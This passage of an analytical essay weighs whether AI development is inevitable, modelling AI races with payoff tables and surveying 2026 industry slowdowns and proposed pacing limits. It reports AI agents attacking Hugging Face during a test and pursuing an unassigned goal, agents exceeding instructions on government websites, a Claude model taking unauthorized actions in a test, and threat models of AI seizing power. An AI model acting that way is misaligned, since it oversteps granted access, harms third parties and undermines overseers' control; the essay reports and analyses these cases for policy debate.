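The gap is short, but revenue measures what customers have already decided to buy. The chips were available because companies had paid for them, so the example shows how quickly a model followed investment, and investment is what is in dispute. The founders also picked a model that OpenAI built when it was already convinced that larger models would work. Garrison Lovely writes in The Guardian that the gap for GPT-2 was more than a decade. A theory of how fast inventions follow their prerequisites has to explain both gaps. The obvious explanation is that by 2020 many more people thought the attempt was worth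 the money.

Drago lists several decisions that caused that change. Google published its research on the Transformer when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors who expected no return, and it released ChatGPT although most people there doubted that it would succeed. He concludes that AI arrived decades early because people chose to push it. "Decades" is a guess, since nobody can observe what would have happened if Google had kept its research secret, and someone would eventually have been tempted to develop AI as chips got cheaper. But if he is even partly right, when AI arrived depended on a handful of organizations.

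Some inventions go unused for much longer. The French chemist Édouard Bénédictus discovered shatterproof glass by accident and put it away in a cupboard. He took it out again only when cars had created a market for it, according to *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* in Nautilus. A determinist can reply that demand is also a prerequisite, so the glass appeared on time. But if prerequisites include everything an invention needs, including buyers, then the second step is true by definition and no longer gives legislators a reason to think that anything is beyond their control.

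### The Aztecs and the wheel

For the third step, the founders use the example of the Aztecs, whose civilization had developed separately from Spain's for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés encountered it in 1519. Both the Spanish and the Aztecs had irrigated farms, cities on rectangular grids, the concept of zero, dyed cotton, currency, monarchs, tax officials and standing armies. The founders see the same pattern in biology, where vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses, separately evolved similar camera-like eyes.

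Drago's counterexample is the wheel. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but had no carts to run on them. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull carts, but Drago points out that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. The llama example is weaker than the wheelbarrow one, since pack animals may simply work better than carts on mountain paths.

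He also cites a geared device that Greeks built in the second century BC to calculate astronomical events. Nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. In large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas, people never formed states but organized themselves in other ways. Evolution also produces more variety than the example of the eye suggests, since spiders have eight eyes and people can't fly. Physics may leave only a few good ways to focus an image, but organisms can survive in many different ways.

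The list of similarities is also selective. The Spanish had arrived in ocean-going ships, with guns and steel, and the Aztecs had none of these. The Aztecs might have developed them eventually, as a determinist could argue, but such convergence allows for long delays. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia more than 2,000 years before it appeared in Mesoamerica. Even if both societies would eventually have developed the same technologies, the comparison provides little evidence about whether a technology must arrive in this decade or the next century.

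### Different routes down the valley

Not all determinists accept the founders' conclusion. *Water Above the Ocean* comes from a self-described technodeterminist who believes that the way a society produces things largely shapes it. Rice farmers need shared irrigation, for example, so they depend on a larger group than wheat farmers do. Plow farming rewards physical strength, while hoe farming lets women do more of the valuable work, which tends to make societies less patriarchal.

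These examples are about what a technology does once people have it, whereas the Mechanize founders' claim is about which technologies people will have. The two kinds of determinism are easy to confuse, but they have opposite implications for policy. If technology shapes society this strongly, any influence over which technology comes first is worth more.

The essay also uses the founders' own metaphor to argue against them. Much of the world's water is in clouds, lakes and glaciers, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. The Amish still live without much of modern technology, and Thailand still has a king and a law against insulting him. But the Amish are a small community inside a powerful country that protects them. Their example is good evidence that a group can decline a technology, but not that it can stop others from building it.

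The essay's stronger example is the end of the British Empire. According to the essay, Britain was bound to lose its colonies. But Canada and Australia became independent gradually, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. If AI that can do all human work is coming, the laws and institutions in place when it arrives could similarly affect how much harm it causes.

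A believer in contingency can go further and argue that a few people and moments matter far more than the rest. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A different officer might have started a nuclear war, after which nobody would have built AI for a long time. On this view, the effects of many such moments accumulate, so possible histories diverge more over time.

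If one inventor fails and another tries the same thing, the failure may make little difference in the long run. An early event has lasting effects when it changes what is worth doing later. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but a script with thousands of characters made it expensive to use, and printing changed Europe more quickly. Computers now set Chinese type easily, so in a sense that difference has disappeared, but only after Europe had had several centuries of cheap books. Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 to report a missile warning as a false alarm shows that one person can matter enormously in a crisis. It doesn't show that one researcher who declines to build a model will change much, because a rival can build it instead, while nobody else was in a position to make Petrov's decision in those few minutes.

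### Does AI that replaces workers have a substitute?

The last steps carry most of the weight, and the founders' theory of bans is more careful than their stream metaphor. Governments could restrict nuclear power, they argue, because people could burn coal or gas instead, but many states built nuclear weapons because nothing else was nearly as powerful. One can write the idea as a comparison. A company or state has reason to break a ban if:

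value of the banned technology − value of the best legal substitute > chance of getting caught × penalty

The founders think that for AI the left side is so large that no realistic penalty could match it. They illustrate this with two ways to clean rooms. Every room still needs a worker if workers get better vacuum cleaners, but a thousand robots that clean on their own can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

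The arithmetic supports them in the long run. If a person must still do a tenth of the work on each task, even infinitely fast AI can raise that person's output only tenfold, or a hundredfold if the share is a hundredth. The person is worth keeping as long as AI can't do the remaining part well, but once it can, a company that keeps the person accepts a limit on output that fully automated competitors don't have.

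Drago's best reply is that policy can change the value of the substitute. Renewable energy once cost far more than fossil fuels. Governments subsidized it and investors backed it before it could compete, and manufacturers learned to make the equipment more cheaply as they produced more of it. Now renewable energy competes on price. So a technology with no good substitute today may have one later because people decided to create one. The example is limited, though, because the world still burns a great deal of coal, oil and gas alongside renewables.

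For AI, Drago proposes systems that help people do their jobs, models that each serve one person and learn from that person's knowledge, and very capable tools for narrow fields. He expects these to improve quickly because they would have more customers than systems sold to employers and their makers would get feedback sooner. He admits that the opportunity may close, since people who lose their jobs to automation will have less to spend on tools that help them compete with it. When he wrote, AI agents were much weaker than they are now, and he thought tools for workers were the more useful product. The price Google was discussing for Mechanize suggests how much companies will now pay for progress in automating jobs.

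Whether a substitute exists also depends on what people want from the technology. A narrow system like AlphaFold might supply much of what a government wants if its goal is new medicines, but a company that wants to stop paying wages needs AI that replaces workers. The left side of the comparison also assumes that whoever builds the technology can use it as intended. AI that its developers could not control might give them no advantage, and a government that believed this would have less reason to break a ban.

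### What would count against the theory?

Early in their essay, the founders write that technologies emerge "almost spontaneously" once the conditions are right. Later they claim only that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Drago objects that no evidence could refute the later claim, because the founders can say that any technology people develop had such advantages and that any they don't develop lacked them.

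The objection fails because people can estimate a technology's advantage from prices, military plans or expert forecasts before seeing who adopts it. There is also an independent reason to require that the advantage be "quick". The founders set aside human cloning because its benefits would take decades to arrive, and ordinary investors also distinguish between quick and distant gains. Few governments would break a treaty for such a distant gain, since at a discount rate of 7 percent, $100 in thirty years is worth about $13 today.

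A fair test would look for a technology that met these conditions:

1. Before anyone had adopted or rejected it, informed people expected it to bring a large economic or military gain within about ten years.
2. Several states or companies could have built it.
3. No substitute offered most of the same gain at a similar cost.
4. They all went without it for several decades because of a law, treaty or shared norm.

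One clear case would damage the theory, and several would refute it as a general rule. The fourth condition needs a deadline in years, set in advance, because the founders allow for delay. Without one, they can say that any successful ban hasn't failed yet.

The narrower claim has some content, but most of the earlier evidence doesn't support it. Nobody was trying to ban aluminum or telephones, and the Aztecs had no ban on the wheelbarrow. The remaining evidence is four failed restrictions, on nuclear weapons, printing, industrial machinery and encryption, and two apparent successes that the founders explain away. The founders chose these six cases to support their own argument, and the sample is too small and selective to establish a law of history.

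### How long could a delay last?

The founders concede that governments may be able to delay or regulate a transformative technology. This is a large concession because if a law could delay AGI from 2035 to 2050, then AGI by 2035 is not inevitable, even if AGI eventually is.

The theory also assumes that humanity's ability to cooperate is fixed. Past bans failed among governments that had little means of checking on one another, and better verification or negotiation could make a future ban last longer. Suppose a first agreement delays AI by five years, and each year of delay, including the added time, lets governments build enough trust and monitoring to extend it by six months. The total delay would be ten years. If each year added another full year, the delay could continue indefinitely. Nobody knows the real figure, and it may be close to zero. New institutions could take a century to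 build, while the technology may need only a decade or two, so anyone relying on better coordination has to show that it can improve faster than AI does.

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the essay and is now at Google DeepMind, thinks there may be some time before full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), recorded with Patel in November, he gave a median date of 2040, meaning he considers it as likely to come after that year as before. He gave a roughly 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while the other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50 percent. They disagree mainly about whether AI models could keep speeding up AI research on a fixed supply of chips. Erdil doubts that the evidence for this is strong enough. Although he and his co-author Matthew Barnett both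 believe in inevitability, they had already disagreed about dates in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*.

Erdil told Patel that it is too early to pause, which leaves open whether a pause could work later. According to Patel's summary, Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a workable plan for advanced AI, and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if making superintelligence go well requires a global treaty.

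## Does competition leave companies and states a choice?

The founders of Mechanize think AI offers gains too large for anyone to pass up. Competition adds the fear of losing to a rival. A company or state might prefer that nobody built AGI and still try to build it, because it expects its rivals to go ahead anyway and doesn't want them to get there first. If they all reason this way, they all race, and each can say the others left it no choice.

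This pressure is structural, meaning that the incentive pushes whoever holds a position toward the same act. Replacing one chief executive with a more cautious one would not remove it. But its strength depends on what the competitors stand to gain or lose and what they expect of each other. A simple game can show when they could still choose restraint.

### A race that nobody wants

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide once whether to race or hold back, without seeing the other's decision. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

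| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, so it doesn't need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because A gains the most from racing when it is sure B will hold back.

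These payoffs leave out the possibility that the race harms the racers. Suppose that if anyone races, both companies face a risk of disaster with an average cost of 3, such as a 10 percent chance of losing 30. Subtracting 3 from both companies wherever at least one of them races gives a different game:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

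A now does better by holding back if B holds back, since 3 is more than 2. If B races, A should still race, because it faces the disaster either way and might as well compete for the prize. So A's decision depends on p, the probability that B holds back:

A's average payoff from holding back = 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3

A's average payoff from racing = 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

Holding back is better when p is above one half. Two companies with the same goals and fears can therefore end up either racing or holding back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

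A larger disaster makes restraint easier but doesn't guarantee it. If the harm from the disaster is d, and d is more than 2, A should hold back when p, the chance that B will hold back, is above 1/(d − 1). That threshold is 25 percent when d is 5 and 10 percent when d is 11. But if A is certain that B will race, A should race too, however large d is.

That last result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. Suppose instead that a second racer raises the harm from 3 to 4.5, because each racer cuts back on testing to keep up with the other. If B races, A then gets −3 by holding back and −3.5 by racing, so A should hold back whatever B does. Much of the disagreement about AI races is about how much danger a second racer adds.

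A also has to consider what B believes. If B thinks AI carries no risk of disaster, B is playing the first game and will race. A's best reply is then to race as well, even if A is right about the danger.

### What trust and verification can change

In the second game, an inspector who raises p from 0.4 to 0.6 changes A's decision without changing A's preferences. Inspection has no effect in the first game if the companies play only once, because racing is the better choice even against a rival who is certain to hold back.

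Inspection can help in the first game if the game continues, because B can then respond to cheating. Suppose the payoffs in the first table arrive every month, A values each month at 90 percent of the month before, and B will race forever once it discovers that A is racing. If B takes k months to find out, A does better by holding back when 0.9<sup>k</sup> is at least one half, which is true for up to six months. An inspector who catches cheating within six months can therefore keep two selfish companies to an agreement, unless a lead of a few months is enough to win for good.

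Penalties work even when companies don't trust each other. In the first game, if a law reduces the payoff of any company that races by more than 2, holding back becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. In the second game, any penalty above 1 is enough, because fear of the disaster already discourages racing. A company that wants to slow down therefore has a reason to ask for a law that binds its rivals as well as itself.

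### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

Formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability equal to that team's s.

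A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The letter e stands for enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to each other. When two teams know each other's capability, it takes only a few lines to find how careful the leader can afford to be. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the follower must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of almost s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives the follower s(1 − e). The follower will accept second place if:

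s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e or 1, whichever is lower. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Either halving the enmity or doubling the lead reduces that to 60 percent. So in this model, preserving America's lead over China and improving relations with China could both make the race safer.

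Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners. But information about whether a rival is keeping an agreement can reduce the danger, as the simpler game shows, so the effect of disclosure depends on what companies disclose.

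### The case for racing China

Between states, the argument usually concerns China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, trace it through American policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The government's later AI Action Plan had "Winning the Race" in its title. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a 2024 essay that the survival of the free world would be at stake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four premises behind such statements:

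1. It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
2. A state that controls AGI while its rivals don't will have a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate all of them.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
4. Some other state is racing to AGI, or probably will.

The usual fear is that an authoritarian government would use the advantage to make its rule permanent and spread it abroad. If the United States stopped and China went on alone, the danger of losing control of AI would remain, and there would also be a danger of Chinese domination. Supporters of racing also say that AI's benefits are worth having sooner, that safety researchers need powerful models to study, and that a small lead could become a large one once AI speeds up AI research.

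### The case against, premise by premise

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept the first premise for the sake of argument. They doubt the second, because a country may need to be many steps ahead to dominate its rivals, and such a lead is hard to keep. A follower can train its models on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's model. On one five-level security scale, experts generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3, while only level 5 would reliably keep out the most capable states. A rival that expected to lose could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers.

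An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, could in principle produce a large enough lead. But it would also make AI harder to control, and a state can't use an advantage it doesn't control. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right about this, winning would be worth less and losing would be less terrible than supporters of racing think.

On the third premise, they grant that it matters who wins but argue that the winner would still be in danger. They describe five ways that AI could cause a catastrophe:

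- An AI with the wrong goals takes power.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to take power.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- A series of smaller shocks leads to the collapse of society.
- People gradually hand over control because everyone who keeps it falls behind.

Making AI follow its developers' intentions would directly address only the first. AI could also upset nuclear deterrence, for example by helping a country find its enemy's submarines. A country that feared losing its ability to retaliate might put its weapons on higher alert, which would endanger everyone, including the winner of the race.

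Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reject the fourth premise, at least as of 2025. Governments were putting relatively little money into frontier models, researchers still moved between companies and countries, and many leading models had weights that anyone could download. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's rhetoric nor its investments showed that it was pursuing a race to AGI. This part of their case is now the most out of date, at least on the American side. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot". In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, however, a large lead also gives the leader room to be cautious. Amodei argues in his November essay that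 the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing gives safety researchers less time with each model. If a race doubles the speed of development, they have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of testing models for dangerous behavior, which is of little use if a company that finds a problem is under too much competitive pressure to stop. Passing laws and negotiating treaties also takes time, however fast AI improves.

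### Do the numbers support restraint?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also put their argument in payoff tables. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone has a payoff of 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and holding back alone 0. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because a race is dangerous, then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

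They are right in the strict sense, but racing is still the safer choice under their payoffs. If the rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A country that sees even a small chance that its rival will race should therefore race too. They lower the payoff when both countries race, but they subtract no penalty for disaster when only one does. Such a penalty would make holding back the better response to a rival that holds back, as in the second game above.

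The rest of their case depends on effects that this table leaves out. Cooperation has benefits of its own, such as shared safety research, and a country can influence what its rival does. Suppose the rival holds back with probability p if we hold back, but only with probability q if we race. With their payoffs, holding back is worth 3p and racing is worth 1 + 2q. If p is 0.7 and q is 0.3, holding back is worth 2.1 and racing is worth 1.6. If our choice has no effect on the rival, p = q and racing is always at least as good. The strength of the argument against racing therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that restraint by one side encourages restraint by the other.

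Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, but they think no country is ever in that position. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed one way to influence a rival, called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could delay superintelligence but not prevent it permanently, since better algorithms and chips would eventually let states build it without large data centers that are easy to attack. The threats could also start a war if one side wrongly concluded that the other was close to success. They prefer agreements that states can verify and enforce.

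### Companies slow down

In the first game, no company should ever slow down alone. In the second half of 2026, two of them did so repeatedly.

| Announced | Company | What it delayed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models; its largest planned run, with no end date | A cyberattack by its own agents and the hacking ability of a coming model, Astra |
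| Around September 1 | Anthropic | Several weeks of training on unreleased models | Two safety incidents reported in late July |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | Unexpected behavior by agents on government websites |
| November | Anthropic | The next model's pretraining, by at least six weeks; general release of new frontier models | Better security, alignment and filters against misuse |

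In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. On August 7, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its Astra model until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called this possibly the first time that a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking ability.

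In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs involving Astra were waiting for more secure computers. The company said the changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". New monitoring also used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Anthropic then disclosed its own summer pause, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. In one of the incidents that led to the pause, a Claude model took unauthorized actions during a British government test.

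OpenAI paused training in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Condon quotes a company statement that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that OpenAI expected to pause again in future. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, OpenAI later said that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models that month, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

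Anthropic's November delay is the most interesting because no accident prompted it. Amodei said that the company had proactively moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January (Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). It will postpone further if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

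### Amodei's plan

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down in his September essay. One was recursive self-improvement, which had sped up AI development since the summer. The other was the Hugging Face attack, in which a group of agents pursued a goal that nobody gave them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. His plan has three steps:

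1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast unchecked AI can advance.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

In the game, the evaluators make each company more confident that its rivals are holding back. Anthropic committed to this step on its own and has since begun working with evaluators, but it can't take the other two steps alone. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. In the third step, he would keep export controls on chips while negotiating with China.

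In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He thinks a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm caused by their carelessness.

Amodei also believes that competition can improve safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race toward superintelligence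 as well as safety, and that it could do some of the same good from second place. He also considers the safety standard at the "top" far too low.

### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry slowdown in early September. On the same day, the company reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). A few days later, Altman told employees that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement could be difficult (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

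Pachocki made a more specific proposal on November 22. He wants companies to agree on limits that none of them will cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a defined milestone. He thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, as Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reported, and that capabilities could then outrun monitoring. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

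perplexity = e<sup>L</sup>, where L is the average of −ln(the probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Lower scores mean better predictions, and 1 is perfect. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives OpenAI's own published results as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and less than 0.8 for its newest models. These must be logarithms, since perplexity can't fall below 1. If they are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to below about 2.2.

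Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledges that competitors can see from the figures where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. A researcher at the evaluator METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thinks perplexity would be a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. But according to 凤凰网, Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from longer reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became more capable in other ways. Pachocki also suggests other measurements, but does not say what the first limit should be or when it should start.

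On November 30, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but want to limit how far superintelligence can exceed people and to raise that limit as confidence in safety grows. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly obedient AI if it were far beyond their understanding. Shared standards, they say, would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones.

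Altman and Brockman did not explain who would enforce these standards, and unlike Amodei they did not call for government involvement. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as the essay, calls their idea of evolving limits "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That may be unfair, since a limit that rises as safety improves can still bind today, but theirs doesn't bind anyone yet because it has no number, date or enforcer.

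### How much did the slowdowns cost?

The pauses show that competition leaves companies some choice. Both companies slowed down before any law required it and without a promise that the other would do the same. OpenAI was under considerable pressure at the time. Its revenue rose 18 percent to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while its operating loss grew to $12.3 billion, according to 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. Anthropic's revenue was more than $11.5 billion.

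But the pauses were short. Customers had Astra by September 11, about five weeks after OpenAI said it would slow down, and the company released two cheaper models later that month (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*). Some of the known costs were also small. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face attack, at most about 0.1 percent of its loss for the quarter. Over time, the monitoring may reduce work more than the pauses did. If a 20 percent overhead comes out of a fixed supply of chips, it reduces the monitored work by about 17 percent for as long as it lasts, while a two-week pause takes up only 4 percent of a year.

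Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of its lead, and a six-month delay would leave it three months behind. So a company may be able to pause for some weeks but not for a year, though nobody tested this in 2026. The 14-day wait would lengthen Anthropic's development cycle by about 15 percent if it finished a frontier model every three months and its research stopped during each wait. But the research will continue, because employees can keep using the previous model.

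Three of the four slowdowns followed accidents, when carrying on as before would have been unusually risky for the company itself. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI faced worried lawmakers and the chance that its next accident would be worse. Such risks fall mainly on the company that creates them, so they act as a penalty for racing and give it a reason to pause even if its rivals continue.

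Outsiders also can't easily tell caution from other motives. 刘 reports that skeptics asked what evidence would let anyone outside OpenAI check its safety work. Some suspected that companies might start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. Embedded evaluators could settle these doubts if they were free to publish what they found.

### Who gains from common rules?

Critics have long suspected that AI companies ask for regulation to protect themselves from competitors. They repeated the charge in July, in response to the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier*. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists regulatory capture among the complaints, along with naivety about China and the objection that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself. In August, David Sacks, an investor who has advised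 Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) replied in Fortune that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

The game partly supports these critics. Even with no risk of disaster, both companies prefer mutual restraint, which gives them 3 each, to a race, which gives them 1 each. A safety agreement could therefore look much like a cartel from outside. A company would have reason to ask for common rules whether it feared AI or only wanted to spend less on competing, so the request alone is weak evidence of its motives.

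Which companies a rule favors depends on its details. Rules with high fixed costs, such as expensive licenses, favor large companies because small ones can't spread the cost over as many customers. A ceiling on capability can help companies that are behind, since the leaders have to wait while others catch up. Amodei's opposition to weakening liability goes against Anthropic's commercial interests, as a company seeking only protection would probably ask for immunity in return for accepting regulation. The chip export controls he supports serve those interests better, because they hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals.

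Amodei answers that Anthropic has advocated regulation for years, even when critics accused it of hype or regulatory capture. In November he added that the company had several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Its unilateral steps are better evidence than its advocacy because they constrain Anthropic but not its rivals. Pachocki could likewise point to the figures that OpenAI gave its competitors for free. None of this proves that the companies are acting purely for the public good, but a rule can be good even if it helps the company that supports it.

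The companies can't solve the problem among themselves. Altman has said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, yet OpenAI asks for shared standards so that careful companies don't lose out. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman explained to employees three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that getting every developer to agree will be difficult. Fauchet (2026) writes in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that "Voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them" and that the same is true of countries. He wants the companies to agree on limits first and then take them to Washington, Beijing and Brussels.

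Trump considers fears about AI overblown, according to Condon. A government that sees no risk of disaster is playing the first game, in which racing is always the better choice. If China's leaders think Washington sees no such risk, racing may be their best response even if they fear disaster themselves. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information on the dangers of AI and to coordinate on safety. If they do, each government could learn more about the risks and about how seriously the other takes them.

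## Have societies held back technologies that promised large gains?

Payoff tables can show when rivals should hold back, but not whether people do so when they have a lot to gain. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that they do it all the time. She thought people worried about AI were applying a double standard. They had spent years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but thought it too ambitious to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. She argued that slowing AI deserved serious thought, not that it was necessarily right.

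Grace writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Many of those not pursued would be useless, but she also lists about ten valuable ones that people seem to have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, genetic engineering and a good deal of medicine. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills 500,000 people a year worldwide. Sometimes a technology is delayed because nobody tries to develop it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

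Grace also says people tend to treat any force that isn't zero as unlimited. They assume that because AI is profitable, nothing could discourage anyone from building it, or that a delay is worthless unless it is permanent. The criticism is fair, but her list is a set of guesses, as she says herself, and it doesn't show how much anyone gave up or why.

### The technologies nobody built

For AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, researchers look for cases that pass a stricter test. Someone might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology, but passed it up because of harm that would fall on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three cases that they have investigated:

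- **Geoengineering.** Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, but climate scientists and activists have opposed even small experiments.
- **Nuclear power.** Many countries have banned it or made it very expensive.
- **Human challenge trials.** Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner, but nobody ran such a trial until regulators had approved several vaccines.

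AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes from these cases that regulators tend to refuse approval because they are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful. It also concludes that a few respected scientists can create or break a taboo. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold in two years.

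The main reason to doubt that these were real temptations, according to the same summary, is that nobody could have captured most of the value. Cooling the planet would benefit nearly everyone a little, and a company that finished its vaccine two months early might have sold about the same number of doses. But a company that automates office work can charge for it, and that profit is harder to give up than a benefit shared by the whole world.

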